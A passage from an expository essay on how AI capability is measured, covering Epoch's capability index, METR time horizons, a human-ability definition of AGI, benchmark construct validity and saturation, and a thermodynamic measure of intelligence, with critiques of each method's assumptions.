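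Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the underlying approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. A question that no model has solved presents a more severe form of the same problem. Epoch's current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

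Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long people need to do them. The estimated capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR's method also uses IRT but ties ability to human working time. Epoch gives up that easily understood unit to combine many kinds of benchmarks.

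*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between ECI and an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. This is some evidence that the arithmetic is sound, but newer models are better at almost everything, so any two broad indexes would probably rise together. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their formula underestimated Claude models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and overestimated several of their scores on GeoBench, which involves images.

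ECI also does not account for how a model acquired its ability. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate the index, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. In Chollet's terms, the index measures skill without accounting for priors and experience.

### Human abilities as the yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also draws on psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on which human test scores correlate.

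The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total and divided into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
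| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total depends on the equal weights. GPT-5 would score 100% if only mathematics counted and 0% if only storing new memories counted. The choice of weights therefore affects the total much as the choice of reference machine affects universal intelligence, but here anyone can see the weights and recalculate.

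Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their definition specifies tasks rather than a data set or an automatic test. People check by hand whether a system can do the tasks. This makes it harder to train a model on the test, but also makes scores slow to produce. In August 2026, the definition's website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

This scheme excludes questions that no educated adult can answer, whether or not a machine can solve them. A system that matches people on everything scores 100%, the same as a far better system.

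Other definitions of AGI use different criteria. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only performance-based definitions supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychology or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones was the only person who chose and scored the definitions, and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, before models reached nearly perfect scores on the ARC games. Some verdicts may have changed since, but the definitions still measure different quantities, so computing K exactly would not settle which one to use.

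### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the concept it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
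| Reused earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. Reusing material can also limit what a test measures. Some mathematics benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an American competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so success is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate. When second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

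In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used the results to check the benchmarks' validity. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly (convergent validity), while a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity).

The 17 capability benchmarks often failed the second condition. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same capability. Rankings on safety benchmarks agreed only weakly, even among tests of the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

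The range of models sampled partly explains the capability result. The open models had from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a much larger model usually knows more and reasons better, so scores on the two kinds of test would rise together even if knowledge and reasoning were distinct abilities. Still, current benchmarks seem to do little to separate what a model knows from how well it reasons, which is close to the distinction Chollet wanted his formula to make.

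*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor construct validity, misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming.

### Why tests wear out

A benchmark stops being useful when all the best models do equally well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measure it from the gap between the best model and the fifth best:

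saturation = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

By their measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those compiled by experts were less likely. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so that comparison is weak.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 94%. With 100 effective questions, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points and the saturation index is 0.91, classed as very high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.32 points and the index is practically zero. When they tried both calculations, the order of the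 benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The finding about age is therefore more secure than the count of 29.

Each time a test saturates, designers write a harder one. Hernández-Orallo's main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) put models of several generations on one capability scale by linking them through ten benchmarks that many models had taken. Item response theory can extend a scale this way as long as successive generations of tests and models overlap.

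But someone still has to write questions that the newest models fail and whose answers people can check, which gets harder as the models improve. C-test ONE's ratings in bits ease this problem, but its reference machine could certify questions only up to 380 bits.

### The substitutes side by side

| Substitute | What it measures | What fixes the scale | Control of priors and training | How to game it | Does it predict performance elsewhere? |
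|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled programs (AIQ) | Average reward in random environments | The programming language and the number of rounds | All agents face the same programs, but testers tune each agent's settings | Tune an agent to the language's typical programs | Unknown; tests used one language and small variations on it |
| Questions rated by Kt (C-test ONE) | The rating at which a model succeeds half the time, in bits | The reference language model | Fresh questions; the reference model's knowledge counts as free | Train on the question generator | Correlation of 0.76 with ECI, for ten models |
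| ARC puzzles | Share of puzzles solved exactly | The designers' choice of puzzles | A list of assumed knowledge, three examples and hidden puzzles | Train on millions of synthetic puzzles | Scores on the first set did not at first carry over to the second |
| ARC games | Actions needed, compared with people | The number of actions people needed | A list of assumed knowledge, hidden games and rules for harnesses | Train on similar games or build knowledge into the harness | Unclear; GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a full video game but first scored 7.8% |
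| Code length | Bits needed to encode a text | The choice of text and whether the model's size counts | Strong if the size counts, weak if it doesn't | Memorise the text or exploit its formatting | Strong correlation with test scores, though the relationship may differ for code |
| Item response theory (ECI) | Ability relative to other models | Two anchor models | None | Train for the component benchmarks | Explains 85% of the variation in METR's (log) time horizons |

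Only code length that includes the model's size counts everything a system brings to the test. The other methods limit or ignore prior knowledge without measuring it. Uncomputability is a real obstacle to measuring it, because prior knowledge is a difference between two complexities, and upper bounds on the complexities don't determine their difference.

### Complexity as a guide to design

Designers can use Kolmogorov complexity to decide what a test should look like without estimating it. Hernández-Orallo says that the formalism behind ARC "plays no operative role in the test", and it is true that no score depends on it. But Chollet designed the puzzles to limit two terms in the formula, prior knowledge and experience, so the theory shaped the test, much as Gurevich said it could.

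Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, argues for this kind of use explicitly. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to make rare but valid outcomes more likely than they would be without the system:

I = (P − δ) / δ

Here δ is the probability of the outcomes under a passive baseline, and P is their probability when the system acts. If a system raises the chance of a good outcome from one in a million to one in ten, I is about 100,000.

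Chattopadhyay calls K uncomputable and dependent on the machine, but finds "the useful point" in the structure of a description. One can describe an object by first describing a class it belongs to and then giving its position in a list of the class:

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂(size of S), up to a small error

For an English sentence, S could be the set of all interpretable sentences of ordinary length. The paper uses an estimate of 5 × 10^21 such sentences, so identifying one by its position in a list of them takes about 72 bits. This separates the rules that make a sentence valid from the choice of one valid sentence. The measure needs the same separation because random noise is also rare but shouldn't count as intelligent.

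Instead of a reference machine, the measure requires a choice of baseline, test of validity and level of detail. Chattopadhyay regards these choices as conditions for a meaningful measurement rather than defects, which is reasonable if everyone comparing systems makes the same choices.

The numerical estimates are much weaker than the definition. Chattopadhyay assumes that ten million of the possible sentences are of exemplary quality and that an expert writer always produces one, which gives people an I of 5 × 10^14. GPT-5 gets an eighth of that because its prose carries 0.74 bits of information per character against 0.77 for human prose, a difference of 3 bits over 100 characters. Nobody judged the quality of GPT-5's sentences for this estimate. The same calculation would make a generator of random letters, at about 4.75 bits per character, 2^398 times as likely as an expert to write an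 exemplary sentence, which is impossible because the expert's probability is already 1. The definition excludes noise by requiring validity, but the estimate omits that requirement.
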